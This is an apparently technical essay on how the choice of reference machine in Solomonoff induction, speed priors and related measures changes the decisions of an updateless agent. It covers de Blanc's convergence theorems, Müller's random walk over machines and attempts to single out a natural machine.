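Some verdicts are the same for any positive weights. If policy π does at least as well as σ in every world of a decision problem, and better in at least one, then V(π) > V(σ). For example, if Omega asked for nothing in B and still gave the prize in A to agents willing to go along, going along would be the better policy under every machine. Matching the universe in the first version of the puppy example is also better under every machine.

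A verdict can hold on every machine without this kind of dominance. *Embedded Agency* describes a game in which Alice draws a High or Low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars. Suppose Bob can work out her policy and both of them give High a weight of q. If Alice never shows the card, Bob says q and she loses q². If she shows only Low cards, she loses nothing on a Low card, but Bob takes silence to mean High, so she loses a dollar on a High card and q dollars on average. Since q² is smaller than q for every q between 0 and 1, never showing the card is better on every machine. Hiding does not dominate showing, because when the card is Low, Alice loses less by showing it.

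The result depends on Bob using the same q. Suppose he instead says 1/2 when Alice's policy is to hide every card. That policy then costs her a quarter of a dollar, while a policy of showing Low cards still costs her q dollars on average. If the High world needs two more bits than the Low world on the chosen machine, then q = 1/5, and Alice shows her Low cards.

All of these verdicts assume a fixed list of worlds. When every program counts, dominance disappears, as it does for AIXI in Leike and Hutter's result on Pareto optimality. Suppose two policies give different answers after some history h. A program can call the agent's decision procedure on h and produce a world worth 1 if the procedure gives the first policy's answer, and 0 otherwise. Some universal machine gives this world a weight of 0.9. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, the first policy is then worth at least 0.9 and the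 second at most 0.1. Giving the same weight to a world that rewards the other answer reverses the order. So no strict ranking of two different policies holds on every machine, provided that the agent values worlds like these as described.

### Unbounded utilities

If utilities have no upper or lower limit, the agent may have no ranking on any machine. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, treats the simplest setting, where the agent feeds a number into an unknown function and cares about the number that comes out. The agent knows the function's outputs for finitely many inputs, and gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits them. De Blanc proved that if the utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of any untried input is undefined.

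The proof compares how fast utilities grow with how fast probabilities shrink. Let the record at n be the largest number that any of the first n programs produces on the chosen input. For any computable function, the record exceeds it for infinitely many n. De Blanc turns each record-breaking program into a hypothesis that fits the known data and whose output has a utility at least as large in absolute value as the record. The probabilities of these hypotheses cannot shrink fast enough to compensate, because a positive computable function bounds them from below. Probability times utility is therefore at least 1 in absolute value for infinitely many hypotheses, and a sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

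The extension to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly comes from de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*. It has three main conditions:

- The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, with a computable positive lower bound that depends on the environment's program.
- Utility depends only on the complete sequence of the agent's perceptions.
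- Among the sequences that begin with what the agent has already seen, a program can certify that some have utilities above any given number.

The expected utility of every policy is then either undefined or plus infinity. If a program can instead certify utilities below any given number, the expected utility is undefined or minus infinity. If it can do both, the expected utility is undefined. The theorem does not require the utility function to be computable, and it still applies after the agent has made any finite number of observations.

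Changing the reference machine doesn't help either. The weight 2^(−length) provides the necessary lower bound on any universal machine. A compiler constant only multiplies this weight by a fixed factor, which the growing utilities eventually outweigh.

De Blanc's theorem does not automatically cover V(π), because Dai's agent may care about parts of a world that it never perceives. But the theorem's argument still applies if a fixed routine can turn any program that prints a number N into a world worth at least N to the agent, whatever its policy. The routine adds a fixed number of bits to the program, and the largest N that a program of a given length can print grows faster than any computable function of that length. V(π) therefore has infinitely many terms of at least 1 for every policy.

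De Blanc lists several ways to avoid expected utilities that don't converge. If a utility function doesn't depend on perceptions, whether its expectations are finite depends on the function. An uncomputable utility function can have finite expectations even if it is unbounded. De Blanc's example is an agent that values a sequence of perceptions by its Kolmogorov complexity. The agent could also consider fewer environments. The simplest option is a bounded utility function, which guarantees that every expectation converges.

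Convergence does not guarantee a best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI to general utility functions, requires the utility function to be continuous, so that events far enough in the future make little difference. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, an agent might get a utility of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and 0 if it never does. It should press eventually, but waiting one more step is always better, so it has no best policy whichever machine is chosen.

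A bound on utility also limits how much high stakes can protect a verdict from a change of machine. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, Omega's prize can be worth at most 1. If two worlds have equal weight on one machine, the decision to pay is then sure to survive a 400-bit change only if paying lowers the agent's utility by less than about 10^(−120). If paying lowers it by more, the invariance theorem does not rule out that the agent would refuse on the other machine.

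## Are speed priors and other measures less dependent on the machine?

The verdicts so far came from weighting programs by 2^(−length), which depends on the reference machine. A theorist who dislikes this dependence could try one of the other formulas researchers have proposed. The formula determines which features of a program count, such as its length or running time, but the machine still determines the values of those features. A new formula can change an agent's decisions on the same machine without making the choice of machine matter less.

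### The speed prior

The Solomonoff prior gives a fifty-bit program a weight of 2^(−50) whether it finishes in a second or in 10^100 years. Schmidhuber (2002) objected in *The Speed Prior* that some data that are extremely hard to compute therefore receive high probability.

The speed prior first appeared in Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), a report on computable universes. It is based on an algorithm called FAST, which adapts a search method of Levin's and runs all programs in phases. In phase i, FAST runs every program of at most i bits for 2^(i−ℓ) steps, where ℓ is the program's length. In phase 3, for example, one-bit programs get four steps, two-bit programs get two and three-bit programs get one. In phase 4, all of these get twice as many steps, and four-bit programs get one. Although FAST runs every program, it produces each output as quickly as the fastest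 program for that output, up to a constant factor.

A program of length ℓ that needs τ steps first finishes when 2^(i−ℓ) reaches τ, which happens in phase i = ℓ + log₂ τ, rounded up. Doubling a program's running time therefore delays it as much as adding one bit to its length.

The speed prior gives phase i a factor of 2^(−i) and gives each program within the phase its usual 2^(−ℓ):

The speed prior assigns a string x the value S(x) = Σ_i 2^(−i) Σ_{p →_i x} 2^(−ℓ(p)), where the outer sum runs over all phases i, the inner sum runs over programs p whose output begins with x in phase i, and ℓ(p) is the length of p.

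Schmidhuber motivates the speed prior by imagining a "Great Programmer" who computes all universes by the most efficient method but has limited resources. He therefore postulates that the outputs this method can't compute within time t should have a total prior probability inversely proportional to t.

Take a program with 10 bits that needs 1,024 steps. It first finishes in phase 20 and contributes to every later phase, so its total weight is 2^(−10) · (2^(−20) + 2^(−21) + …) = 2^(−29). Its length has counted twice, by delaying it to a later phase and by lowering its weight within each phase. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, showed that S(x) is, up to a constant factor, the sum of 2^(−2ℓ)/τ. They proposed a variant that counts length only once:

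S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ)/τ over all programs whose output begins with x.

The same program has a weight of 2^(−20) in this variant and 2^(−10) in the Solomonoff prior.

Unlike the Solomonoff prior, both speed priors can be computed to any desired accuracy, though the methods Filan and colleagues give take exponential time for the original and doubly exponential time for the variant. The speed priors' prediction guarantees cover fewer sources than the Solomonoff prior's. If some program can print a sequence in polynomial time, a forecaster who uses either speed prior makes at most on the order of log n errors in the first n bits. For random sources, Filan and colleagues proved a similar bound only for the variant, and it requires a program that can estimate the source's probabilities in polynomial time.

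Penalising time also changes what an agent should expect. Schmidhuber infers that apparently random events, such as particle decay, must come from a short and fast pseudo-random generator. If computing the universe takes time in proportion to its age, the probability that it will last 2^n times as long as it has so far is at most 2^(−n).

A world that runs forever gets no weight under a speed prior, because its running time is infinite. An updateless agent that uses a speed prior must therefore choose a point in each such world at which to stop counting running time. It also needs a rule for worlds whose running time depends on its own policy, because the formula for V(π) assumes that a program has the same weight under every policy.

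### Imitation costs time

The invariance theorem works for the Solomonoff prior because imitating another machine costs a fixed number of bits. Imitation also costs time, and under a speed prior time costs weight. Suppose machine R needs a prefix of c bits to imitate machine T, and takes τ² steps to do what T does in τ. A program with weight 2^(−ℓ)/τ on T then guarantees the same output a weight of only 2^(−ℓ−c)/τ² on R. The loss in bits is

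c + log₂ τ.

The second term is about 40 bits for a program of 10^12 steps and about 400 bits for one of 10^120 steps. Because τ has no upper limit, no constant bounds the loss.

Differences between machines can cause a slowdown of this size. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) recommends machines with several work tapes because those with one tape may be quadratically slower. For example, to check whether two halves of a long string match, a one-tape machine has to move its head back and forth between them repeatedly. A machine with a second tape can copy one half onto it and compare the two side by side.

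Faster simulations are often possible. A machine with two work tapes can simulate τ steps of a machine with any fixed number of tapes in time proportional to τ · log₂ τ, a standard result in complexity theory. If the simulation only multiplies the running time by a fixed factor k, the extra loss is constant, so a bound like the original theorem's holds again.

| Steps needed to imitate τ steps | Loss beyond c bits, for τ = 10^12 | Loss beyond c bits, for τ = 10^120 |
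|---|---|---|
| k · τ | log₂ k | log₂ k |
| τ · log₂ τ | about 5 | about 9 |
| τ² | about 40 | about 400 |

The loss in the logarithmic case is also unbounded, but a program would have to run for about 2^(10^12) steps to lose 40 bits. These figures are all worst-case bounds, since R may have a faster program for the same output. A slowdown that two worlds share also cancels, as shared bits do. But if one world takes 10^12 steps and the other 10^120, and R squares both running times, the ratio of their weights shifts by about 359 bits.

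Some machines do impose the full loss. One example is a machine U_idle that runs every program as the ordinary machine U_nice does, but waits for k steps after the program's kth step. A program that takes τ steps on U_nice takes about τ²/2 on U_idle. Every program has the same length and output on both machines, so their Solomonoff priors are identical. But in the S_Kt variant, a program that takes 10^12 steps on U_nice loses 39 bits on U_idle, and no program can avoid the waiting. A theorist who uses a time-based measure therefore has to choose between machines that would be interchangeable under a length-based one.

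Schmidhuber takes a more favourable view, arguing that a forecaster who uses the speed prior will predict well even if a different computer generated the data, because the prior dominates the speed prior defined on that computer. His argument holds if the reference machine can imitate the other computer with at most a constant-factor slowdown. It fails if the reference machine is U_idle and the other computer is U_nice. Printing n bits takes at least n steps, so in the S_Kt variant, the weight of an n-bit output on U_idle is at most about 2/n of its weight on U_nice.

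An inefficient machine does little harm to prediction. Filan and colleagues prove a logarithmic bound on errors by assuming only that imitating another machine has polynomial overhead. If printing n bits takes n steps on one machine and n² on another, the extra loss is log₂ n bits, or about 30 bits after a billion predictions. An updateless agent can't spread that loss over many predictions, because a 30-bit shift in the ratio between two worlds can reverse a single decision.

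Requiring an efficient machine doesn't rule out U_bad either. U_bad runs U_nice's programs at full speed after one extra bit, and needs about a million steps to print its favoured million-bit string. Those steps add a penalty of 20 bits, but every other million-bit string gets at least as large a penalty on any machine, so the favoured string still has a far greater weight. The original speed prior depends even more on the machine because it counts program length twice. A compiler constant of 30 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^60, or about 10^18, instead of 10^9.

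Under a speed prior, an n-bit output can't have a weight above 1/n on any machine, because producing it takes at least n steps. This limit, which the Solomonoff prior lacks, restricts how much weight a theorist can give to a very long history by choosing a machine, but it doesn't help to rank histories of the same length.

### Machines that revise their output

Schmidhuber also considers measures broader than Solomonoff's. The machines behind the Solomonoff prior cannot change a symbol once they have printed it, whereas Schmidhuber's general machines can change their output any number of times. A program on a general machine counts as describing x if every symbol of its output eventually settles on the right value, even if nobody can tell when that has happened. An intermediate kind of machine can revise its output only if the new version comes later in alphabetical order than the one before.

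Letting a machine revise its output can make descriptions much shorter. Gregory Chaitin's number Ω is the probability that a universal machine halts when its input comes from coin flips. An ordinary machine needs about n bits to describe the first n binary digits of Ω. A machine that can revise its output upwards can run all programs in parallel, add 2^(−ℓ) to a running total whenever an ℓ-bit program halts, and display the first n digits of the total. The total only rises, so every revision is allowed, and the digits eventually settle. The description consists of this routine, which has a fixed length, and the number n, which takes on the order of log n bits. For a million digits, the routine and a few dozen bits for n replace about a million bits.

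Schmidhuber proved that general machines have a similar advantage over machines that revise only upwards. Each of the three kinds includes universal machines, so an invariance theorem holds within each kind, but no constant bounds the difference in complexity between kinds.

A universal machine doesn't guarantee a universal measure, which is one that dominates all others in its class. The class of lower-semicomputable semimeasures has universal members, namely the universal mixtures. The class of measures for machines that revise their output upwards has them too. For any measure in this class and any string x, a program can approximate from below the total probability of all strings from x onwards in alphabetical order. Feeding coin flips to a universal machine of this kind gives a universal member.

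The class of all probability assignments that a machine can approximate with unrestricted revisions has no universal member. The proof, which Schmidhuber credits to Hutter, supposes that P is universal and constructs a rival Q. It divides all strings into blocks, with at least 2n strings in the nth block, and finds the string in each block to which P gives the lowest probability. Q gives that string n times as much probability as P does and gives the others in the block none. P gives every string in the block at least that lowest probability, so Q's total for the block never exceeds P's. But Q exceeds P by a factor of n on the chosen strings, and n grows without limit, so P doesn't dominate Q. A machine can approximate Q by tracking its estimates of P and revising its choice of string. The full proof adds some tolerance so that near-ties don't make the machine switch forever.

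Feeding coin flips to a universal general machine produces a measure that covers everything such machines can describe, but they cannot describe the measure itself. No machine can approximate its probabilities because, even with unlimited revisions, no machine can determine whether an arbitrary program's output will ever settle.

Broader measures therefore don't reduce the dependence on the machine. If a class has a universal member, we can build a version of U_bad for that kind of machine. The choice of weights matters even more in a class without one, because any weights an agent can approximate put some hypotheses at an unbounded disadvantage.

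### Weighing observers as well as worlds

The measures discussed so far don't determine which observer an agent is likely to be within a world. *UDASSA* adds this by combining the universal distribution, another term for Solomonoff's measure, with the "absolute self-selection assumption". Under this assumption, an observer should reason as if its present moment of experience were a random draw from all such moments, weighted by their measure. *Summary of UDASSA* treats conscious entities as informational structures, so a moment of experience can have a measure like any other string of bits.

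Advocates usually assume that a short program for an experience has two parts. The first computes a world, and the second locates an observer in it and outputs what that observer perceives. If the parts take a and b bits, the program contributes 2^(−a−b) to the weight of the experience. In a world with N observers, locating one takes about log₂ N bits on average plus some overhead, or about 33 bits plus the overhead for ten billion observers. The method also works in a world with infinitely many observers, because the locating programs get longer, just as the programs for an infinite list of worlds do.

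The length of the locating program also depends on the reference machine. Suppose Ann and Ben live in the same world and are having identical experiences. On machine R, it takes 40 bits to locate Ann and 45 to locate Ben, while on machine T the lengths are reversed. Someone having that experience should be 97% confident of being Ann on R, but only 3% confident on T. The program for the world is the same for Ann and Ben, so its length cancels. The compiler constants still limit the total change because the world program and the locating program form a single program. But even when there is no doubt about which world is real, the choice of machine now affects who someone should think they are, a question that a measure over worlds leaves open.

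Nobody knows how long the locating programs would be. A program could give coordinates in space and time, number the observers in some order, or search for a pattern, and the shortest method depends on the machine and on how the world's program arranges its data. It is also an assumption that one part of the program computes the world and another locates the observer, since a shorter program might use the same bits for both. If the code for the world also happened to work as a coordinate, whoever was at that coordinate would get an enormous weight by accident. The shortest programs plausibly compute a world at some stage, since that looks like the simplest explanation of most experiences, but it doesn't follow that the code for the world and the code for the observer are separate. Even if observers who are simpler to locate are more probable, we currently have very little idea who those observers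 are.

Dai first proposed UDASSA on a mailing list, according to the wiki page *UDASSA*. He later wrote in *UDT2 and against UD ASSA* (2019) that he had moved away from it before developing updateless decision theory. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (2007), he objects that there are infinitely many universal machines, each with its own universal distribution, and no known way to justify choosing one. He also objects that computation is only a small part of mathematics, and warns that an AI built on this view could never accept that uncomputable phenomena exist, whatever it observed.

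Supporters already knew of the last objection. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, discusses Dai's example of a device that can tell which programs halt. The universal distribution gives such devices probability zero, which suggests that we shouldn't adopt it unless we are certain they can't exist. Using machines that can revise their output partly answers this objection. A machine that revises upwards can print the device's list of answers by starting with a 0 for every program and changing it to a 1 if the program halts. The list then has positive weight, although there are other uncomputable objects that these machines can't print.

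An updateless agent doesn't need the locating program. It chooses one policy for all its copies, so it doesn't have to assign a probability to being any particular copy. But the formula for V(π) still needs weights for the worlds, and Dai's objection about the many universal machines applies to those weights too.

### One machine, two rankings

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, the agent's decision could still depend on the kind of measure. Take the two-program version of counterfactual mugging, in which Omega gives the prize in world A and asks for the money in world B. Suppose that A's program has 100 bits and takes 2^100 steps, or about 10^30, while B's has 150 bits and takes 2^40 steps, or about 10^12. Assume that the running times don't depend on the agent's policy and that no other program for either world matters. With Nesov's amounts, the agent refuses to pay if B has more than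 100 times A's weight.

| Measure | Weight of A | Weight of B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff prior, 2^(−ℓ) | 2^(−100) | 2^(−150) | pay |
| S_Kt variant, 2^(−ℓ)/τ | 2^(−200) | 2^(−190) | refuse |
| Original speed prior, about 2^(−2ℓ)/τ | 2^(−300) | 2^(−340) | pay |

The Solomonoff prior gives A more weight than B because A's program is 50 bits shorter. The S_Kt variant also penalises A by 60 bits relative to B for its longer running time, so B has 1,024 times the weight of A. The original speed prior applies the same time penalty but counts B's extra 50 bits twice, so A has 2^40 times the weight of B.

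## Can one machine be singled out as natural?

Every formula for the weights needs a reference machine, so anyone who wants definite verdicts from an updateless agent has to defend a choice of machine. Most people would agree that U_nice is a better choice than U_bad, but turning this judgement into a criterion is harder. The criterion would also have to be strict, because the verdict in Nesov's counterfactual mugging has a margin of less than seven bits when heads and tails are separate programs. A criterion that accepts machines a hundred bits apart may not settle it.

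### Müller's random walk

U_bad can imitate U_nice after reading one bit, but U_nice needs about a million bits to imitate U_bad. Müller hoped to use this asymmetry to define naturalness. If universal machines imitated one another at random, contrived machines like U_bad should come up rarely. The long-run frequency of each machine could then be its weight in an average of all the machines' priors, and nobody would have to choose a machine.

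Fixing the first input bit of a machine C produces two successor machines. On any input y, one does what C does with 0y, and the other does what C does with 1y. If C is universal, at least one successor is too. The walk starts at a universal machine and moves to a universal successor at every step, with a fair coin deciding if both are universal. From U_bad, the bit 0 leads to a machine that can print only s, so the walk always moves to the other successor, U_nice. To get from U_nice to U_bad, the coin has to produce a specific sequence of about a million bits.

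This is a Markov process, which means that each step depends only on the current state. Müller looked for a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities μ that add up to one and that a further step of the walk leaves unchanged:

μ(V) = the sum of μ(U) · (probability that the walk moves from U to V) over all universal machines U.

No such distribution exists. Müller proves this by constructing a chain of machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. M₁ divides its input into blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. As soon as it finds a block of zeros only, it runs an ordinary universal machine U on the rest of the input. If it finds no such block, it prints a 1 for every complete block. M₁ is universal because it runs U whenever its input begins with 0. If the input begins with 1, what remains is M₂, which works in the same way but starts with a two-bit block. In general, the walk gets from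 M_i to M_{i+1} unless the coin produces i zeros for that block, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−i). The probability that a walk starting at M₁ stays on the chain forever is

1/2 · 3/4 · 7/8 · 15/16 · …,

or about 0.29.

Every universal machine can imitate M₁, so the walk can reach M₁ from anywhere. After each visit, it has at least a 29% chance of never returning. It therefore visits M₁ only finitely many times, and the same holds for every other universal machine, because all of them can imitate one another. Every machine's long-run frequency is zero, so the frequencies don't form a probability distribution. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus because each machine in the chain mostly imitates a slightly modified copy of itself.

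The chain also shows a weakness in the original idea. U_bad is hard to reach, but a machine can be hard to leave without being hard to reach. M_i runs U only after i zeros, so the way back gets longer as the walk moves along the chain. But an ordinary machine can imitate M_i with just a fixed routine and the number i.

The walk does have a stationary distribution on some smaller sets of machines. In Müller's example, the machines can behave differently until a shared reset string, such as 11, appears in their input. They then all run the same universal machine on what follows. From any machine in the set, the next two coin flips trigger a reset with probability at least 1/4, so the walk keeps returning to that universal machine.

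Averaging over such a set can remove some of the quirks of individual machines. Suppose that for every machine in the set, another one prints the same outputs with 0s and 1s exchanged. Then 10111 and 01000 have the same probability, even if each machine gives one of them a higher probability. But someone has to choose the reset string and the machine that runs after it, and this choice can matter as much as the choice of a single machine. Müller defines the probability of a string as the long-run frequency of machines that print it when they get no further input. The walk is at the reset machine at least a quarter of the time. If we choose a reset machine that prints the million-bit string s when it gets no input, s has a probability of at least 1/4, which is not much better than the 1/2 that U_bad gives it.

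### Renaming the outputs

Müller's second proof leads to a much broader conclusion. Let σ be a computable relabelling of strings that never turns two strings into the same one. It might exchange all 0s and 1s, or it might only swap s with the one-bit string 0. Applying σ to everything a machine prints gives a relabelled machine that treats its input exactly as the original does. If the bit 1 takes the walk from C to D, it also takes the walk from the relabelled C to the relabelled D, so the walk over relabelled machines is an exact copy of the original.

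If the set of all universal machines had a stationary distribution, this symmetry would give each string the same probability as every string that a relabelling can turn it into. There are infinitely many of those, so every string would have probability zero, which is impossible. If a smaller set does have a stationary distribution, we can relabel every machine in it to get another set with an equally good distribution, in which s has the probability that the string 0 had before. The way the machines imitate one another gives no reason to prefer either set.

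Müller interprets a relabelling as a change in the names of the things that strings describe. To measure the complexity of the state of a gas, for example, we first have to write the state as a string, and we could list the particles' positions before or after their velocities. Any two such computable encodings differ by a computable relabelling, and the same state can have a different complexity under each, even on the same machine. Müller concludes that every attempt to get rid of the constants must fail because of this ambiguity.

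Agreeing on a machine may therefore not be enough for updateless agents, which also need a rule for which outputs represent which worlds. Two agents with different rules could use the same machine and care about the same worlds in the same way, but one might need ten more bits than the other to describe the world in which Omega pays. They could then disagree about whether to pay Omega.

Müller's argument applies to any criterion that treats a machine and its relabelled versions alike. If U meets such a criterion, so does every relabelled version of U, so the criterion can't select just one machine. This includes any criterion based only on which machines can imitate which and how long a prefix each imitation needs.

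But a criterion could treat some relabellings as worse than others, as people do. Exchanging 0s and 1s seems harmless, while swapping one particular million-bit string with 0 seems contrived. If the swap seems contrived because it takes a million bits to describe, that judgement already depends on a machine, since the length of a description is a program length. To escape Müller's argument, one would need a reason independent of program lengths to prefer some relabellings. Müller hasn't proved that no such reason exists, so the claim that every attempt must fail goes beyond the theorems.

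Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, accepts the ambiguity and builds a theory that uses Solomonoff's prior to predict what an observer will probably see next. He makes only claims that hold for every universal machine, as long as the machine stays fixed once chosen. He links the lack of a correct machine to Goodman's riddle about grue. The set of priors, one for each universal machine, has a symmetry that a single prior lacks. If we exchange 0s and 1s, or apply any other computable relabelling that respects the order in which the bits arrive, each prior turns into another member of the set, and the set stays the same.

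The theory predicts that regularities persist. Suppose a program can check whether a regularity still holds, and the regularity can always continue. As long as it holds, the probabilities that it fails at the next step add up to a finite total, so they must approach zero. The bound on this total depends on the machine, as does Solomonoff's bound on prediction errors. The regularity becomes reliable on every machine, but the theory doesn't determine how soon.

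This helps a forecaster who can wait, but not an updateless agent that considers every program, because no strict ranking of the agent's policies holds on every machine.

### Short compilers in both directions

A more modest approach accepts every machine that is close enough to a standard one. Leike discusses Hutter's suggestion that the standard machine should be able to imitate an acceptable machine with a short prefix. One can also require that the acceptable machine need only a short prefix to imitate the standard one.

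The two requirements exclude different machines. U_bad meets the reverse requirement but not Hutter's. For a long-lived agent, the indifference prior's machine meets Hutter's requirement but not the reverse one.

Suppose a machine is acceptable if it and the standard machine R can each imitate the other with at most L bits. Any two acceptable machines can then imitate each other by way of R with at most 2L bits, so switching between them changes the ratio of two worlds' weights by at most 4L bits. For L = 30, that bound is 120 bits, or a factor of about 10^36. A verdict with a margin of 6.6 bits on one acceptable machine is guaranteed to hold on all of them only if L is at most one bit. A limit of several hundred bits would probably admit the dogmatic prior's machine.

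We can't use the criterion to choose R itself, because the combined requirement is symmetric: if A is close to B, then B is close to A. We can use it to group machines that are close to each other, but not to decide which group is natural. If we took U_bad as the standard, we would have to reject U_nice as contrived, because U_nice needs a million bits to imitate U_bad.

Most universal machines are not close together, which makes the choice of R matter more. There are fewer than 2^101 prefixes of at most 100 bits, and each one makes R imitate a single machine. Since there are infinitely many universal machines, R needs a prefix longer than 100 bits to imitate each of them, with only finitely many exceptions. The same is true for any choice of R and any finite limit in place of 100 bits.

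### Levin's, Chaitin's and Tromp's languages

Bauwens and colleagues see some attractions in having everyone agree on one language. The statement "x is simpler than y" would then have an objective, if somewhat arbitrary, meaning, and theorems could include actual numbers instead of unspecified constants.

In 1977, Levin proposed a method for constructing languages and noted that it allowed several variations. Anyone who adopted the method would therefore still have to choose among them.

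Gregory Chaitin based his 1987 book on a version of LISP, a programming language in which programs are nested lists. He specified a universal computer to run it, but unlike Levin, he didn't claim the language was especially concise. Its main use was to describe one particular value of Ω with explicit equations in whole numbers. Bauwens and colleagues call this more a tour de force than a practical application, and think nobody else has made essential use of the language since.

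Tromp's combinatory logic and binary lambda calculus are stronger candidates, because a universal machine takes only a few hundred bits in either language. But the length of a language's own interpreter isn't a reliable test of naturalness. One of Müller's proofs uses an auxiliary machine that reads the first bit of its input. If the bit is 0, the machine ignores it and starts again with the next one. If the bit is 1, it runs a universal machine U on the rest. The machine can therefore simulate itself with the one-bit prefix 0, even if U is U_bad.

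Small constants in the standard theorems are no better as a test. Bauwens and colleagues show how to obtain them by giving a machine a set of ten-bit codewords. One codeword runs the original machine. Each of the others makes the machine run the rest of its input as a program and apply a chosen function f to the result. The complexity of f(x) is then at most ten bits more than that of x, for perhaps a hundred functions of the designer's choice. If the original machine is U_bad, the new one has all of these small constants, but an eleven-bit program still prints s.

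Tromp's languages come from formalisms that logicians developed for other purposes, which is a good reason to believe that nobody designed them to favour a particular world. But their origin doesn't show that their weights are the right ones for an agent to use.

Agreeing on one of these languages would be more like adopting a convention. We choose units of length by convention too, but switching from metres to feet multiplies every length by the same factor, so comparisons stay the same. Switching from lambda calculus to LISP changes the lengths of some programs more than others, and this can reverse a decision. A shared language would let theorists compare their results, but an agent that prefers to pay Omega under its own weights would have no reason to refuse just because the programs have different lengths in the agreed language.

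### Counting the outputs of small machines

Jean-Paul Delahaye and Hector Zenil ran large numbers of small computing systems instead of choosing a universal machine, and counted how often each string came out. The complexity of a string is within a constant of −log₂ of its probability, so a string that makes up 1/1,024 of the outputs has an estimated complexity of ten bits.

*On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007) compares Turing machines with one-dimensional cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all update together, each according to its own value and those of its neighbours. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) specifies the Turing machines as all those with two states and two symbols. Each machine's rule table has four entries with eight possible instructions each, so there are 8^4 = 4,096 machines. The experimenters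 cut the part of the tape that the head had visited into substrings of a fixed length and ranked the substrings by frequency.

Delahaye and Zenil reported that string frequencies were very stable when they varied the number of steps and the length of the substrings, particularly for the most frequent strings. Data from several real-world sources came close to the same distribution. They thought this could lead to a stable definition of complexity for short strings, "independent of any constant".

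*Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues, 2012) extended the method to machines with five states. There are more than 25 trillion of these, but shortcuts left just under ten trillion to run. The results cover all 4,094 strings of fewer than 12 bits, and most strings of 12 to 16 bits.

A clear advantage of this approach over comparing compilers is that it excludes machines like U_bad, because a small rule table can't hold a million random bits. The experiments also avoid Müller's renaming argument, because they take the symbols on the tape literally and most relabelled versions of a small machine are not small. But this relies on assuming that the number of states is the right measure of a Turing machine's size, and that the tape is the right place to read the output. A different measure of size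 could give a different distribution.

The agreement between Turing machines and cellular automata gives some support to these assumptions, but the two kinds of system are similar, since both store symbols in a row of cells and change them by simple local rules. Few if any of the machines in these experiments are universal, so the invariance theorem doesn't connect their output frequencies with the weights on a universal machine. Bauwens and colleagues describe the frequencies as a replacement for the theoretical probability and put the word "approximation" in quotation marks.

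The method is also limited to very short strings. Moving from five states to six would multiply the number of machines by about 3,600, to roughly 10^17. Describing a world that contains Omega, or even just a set of physical laws, would probably take at least hundreds of bits, which is too long for any experiment of this kind. Agreement on short strings doesn't imply agreement on longer ones, since two universal machines can produce the same ranking of short strings and different rankings of longer ones.

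Even a ranking of worlds would not be enough for an updateless agent, because its choice can depend on how much more weight one world gets than another. Suppose two methods both rank B above A, but the first gives B twice the weight of A and the second gives it a thousand times as much. With Nesov's amounts, the agent would pay under the first method and refuse under the second.

### Physics and human experience

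If mathematics can't single out a machine, facts about the physical world might. Known physical laws seem to fit into fairly short programs in ordinary programming languages. This might be a reason to use such a language as the reference machine, since it makes our world look like the kind we should have expected.

This procedure is odd for an agent that updates on its observations, because it uses the same evidence to choose the prior and then to update it. It is worse for an updateless agent, which is supposed to set its weights before it observes anything. Suppose the agent in the two-program version of counterfactual mugging sees that it is in world B and picks a machine on which B has a short program. B may then get more than 100 times the weight of A, and the agent refuses to pay because its observations have changed its weights through the choice of machine.

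A related proposal is to prefer universal machines that are easy to build from physical parts. But what is easy to build depends on the laws of physics, and an agent in a world with different laws could arrive at a different machine. If the agent uses the laws it has observed, it is again updating on its observations. If it doesn't, it needs weights over possible laws to choose the machine, but the machine was supposed to supply those weights.

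Physics gives better support for restricting attention to computable worlds than for choosing a particular universal machine. Müller notes that attempts to model physically realisable computation have so far led to the same set of computable functions, and that quantum computers don't add to it, although they may be much faster at some tasks. Nobody has identified a physical system that computes anything more. But all universal machines compute the same functions, so this evidence doesn't help to choose between them.

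Human language is another possible source. Bauwens and colleagues discuss how to prove in court that a coin was not fair, and mention a proposal by Yuri Gurevich and Grant Passmore to use a restricted language for specifying the events that would count as evidence. They add that large language models might now serve the same purpose, because a model gives each text a probability that roughly plays the role of 2^(−complexity). They also see an advantage in the huge amount of human experience the models have learned from. For instance, if someone predicted a particular sequence of tosses in advance, that sequence should count as simple, and a model trained on a record of the prediction could give it a higher probability. They acknowledge that people would still have to agree on a model and its training data, and jokingly call the idea science fiction.

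A language model's probabilities reflect what people have observed in this world. This makes the model attractive as a reference in court but a poor one for an updateless agent, because an agent that adopted those probabilities would already have updated on a large part of human history. It might still pay Omega over a new coin toss, but it would give little weight to worlds that this history rules out.

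Our intuitions about which machines are simpler are too coarse to single one out. U_nice clearly seems simpler than U_bad, but we can't use these intuitions to choose between lambda calculus and combinatory logic, and the difference between those two could easily be more than seven bits. Relying on intuition would also make Solomonoff's theory, which was meant to make the idea of simplicity precise, depend on an undefined notion of simplicity. Some people may feel that some machines are obviously simpler than others, in a sense that nobody can yet define but that any sufficiently intelligent being would recognise. This might be true, but human intuitions about simplicity developed in this particular world, and may reflect how our brains work more than anything that beings elsewhere would recognise.

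## Can an agent avoid choosing one machine?

An agent with no reason to prefer one reasonable machine to another could try to use several of them. It could average their weights, act only when they agree, or judge each policy by the machine on which it does worst.

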